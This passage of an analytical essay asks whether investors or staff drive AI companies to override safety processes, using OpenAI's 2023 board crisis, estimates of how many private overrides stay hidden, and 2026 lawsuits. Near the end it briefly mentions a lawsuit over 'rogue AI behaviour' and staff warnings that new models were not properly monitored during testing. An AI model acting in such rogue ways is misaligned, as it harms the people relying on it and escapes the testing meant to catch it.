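A rival explanation for Altman's return in November 2023 is that staff pressure mattered more than investor pressure. Altman and Brockman rallied the staff, and McCauley testified to hearing reports that the two were calling employees to describe "an evil coup". Murati and Sutskever, who had brought complaints about Altman to the directors, both later supported his return. Once more than 90% of the staff had threatened to leave, the board risked losing almost all of the company's employees.

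The order of events supports this explanation. Microsoft had said publicly that it would keep working with OpenAI under new leadership. The board resisted pressure from investors for about two days and gave way only after the staff letter. If employees had accepted Shear, Microsoft would probably have hired Altman, Brockman and a few dozen researchers, and the directors would have kept their seats.

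But the staff might have been less united without somewhere to go. Altman could have started a new company, but raising money and finding enough computing power would have taken months. Microsoft could offer jobs, computing power and a license to the existing models almost immediately. Employees and executives put most of the pressure on the board, while Microsoft made it much less risky for them to threaten to leave. Nobody can say with confidence whether they would have gotten Altman reinstated without that help.

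Executives can also get around a safety process without an investor's help. If Murati's account is accurate, Altman tried to take a model past the internal safety board by misreporting what the lawyers had said. An executive who wants to launch a product on time may do what an impatient stockholder would want, and outsiders could easily mistake the result for investor pressure.

Employees have much less power when only a few of them object than when 700 threaten to resign, which can bring down a board in a day. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company ignored emails from some staff warning that it wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Employees are also more likely to unite over a popular chief executive and a share sale than over a technical safeguard.

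### Pressure that leaves no record

The known cases are a poor sample. Most involve OpenAI, which has had a boardroom crisis, a major lawsuit and many former employees willing to talk. Other developers may have had fewer overrides, or may have kept them quiet. Dramatic failures like the 2023 boardroom crisis also attract far more reporting than private concessions, such as a chief executive agreeing by phone to cut two weeks from a test.

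Suppose each private override had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public. The chance that five overrides would all stay hidden would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Finding no clear case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. It is better evidence against frequent overrides, because the chance that 30 would all stay hidden is about 4%.

Some investor pressure would leave no record, even in private files. A manager who expects an investor to object to a delay may never propose it, and the investor may never learn that anyone considered it. Outsiders who know about a large funding round may also wrongly assume that investors demanded a shorter test, when the company shortened it because the engineers finished early.

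Some safety decisions have survived despite their cost to investors. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model and later paused new advanced releases. Investors either accepted these decisions or failed to stop them, which shows that they can't prevent every costly safety decision. However, companies may propose only the ones they expect investors to tolerate.

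Lawsuits are among the few ways to learn what investors said in private. The public learned the names in Microsoft's text messages only in 2026, about two and a half years after the executives sent them, and only because Musk sued. In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI, seeking a court order requiring it to test and develop its models safely (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026)). If that case goes far enough, the state could obtain internal messages about why particular tests went ahead. Investors' messages would become public only if they were relevant to those decisions, and a settlement could keep them private.
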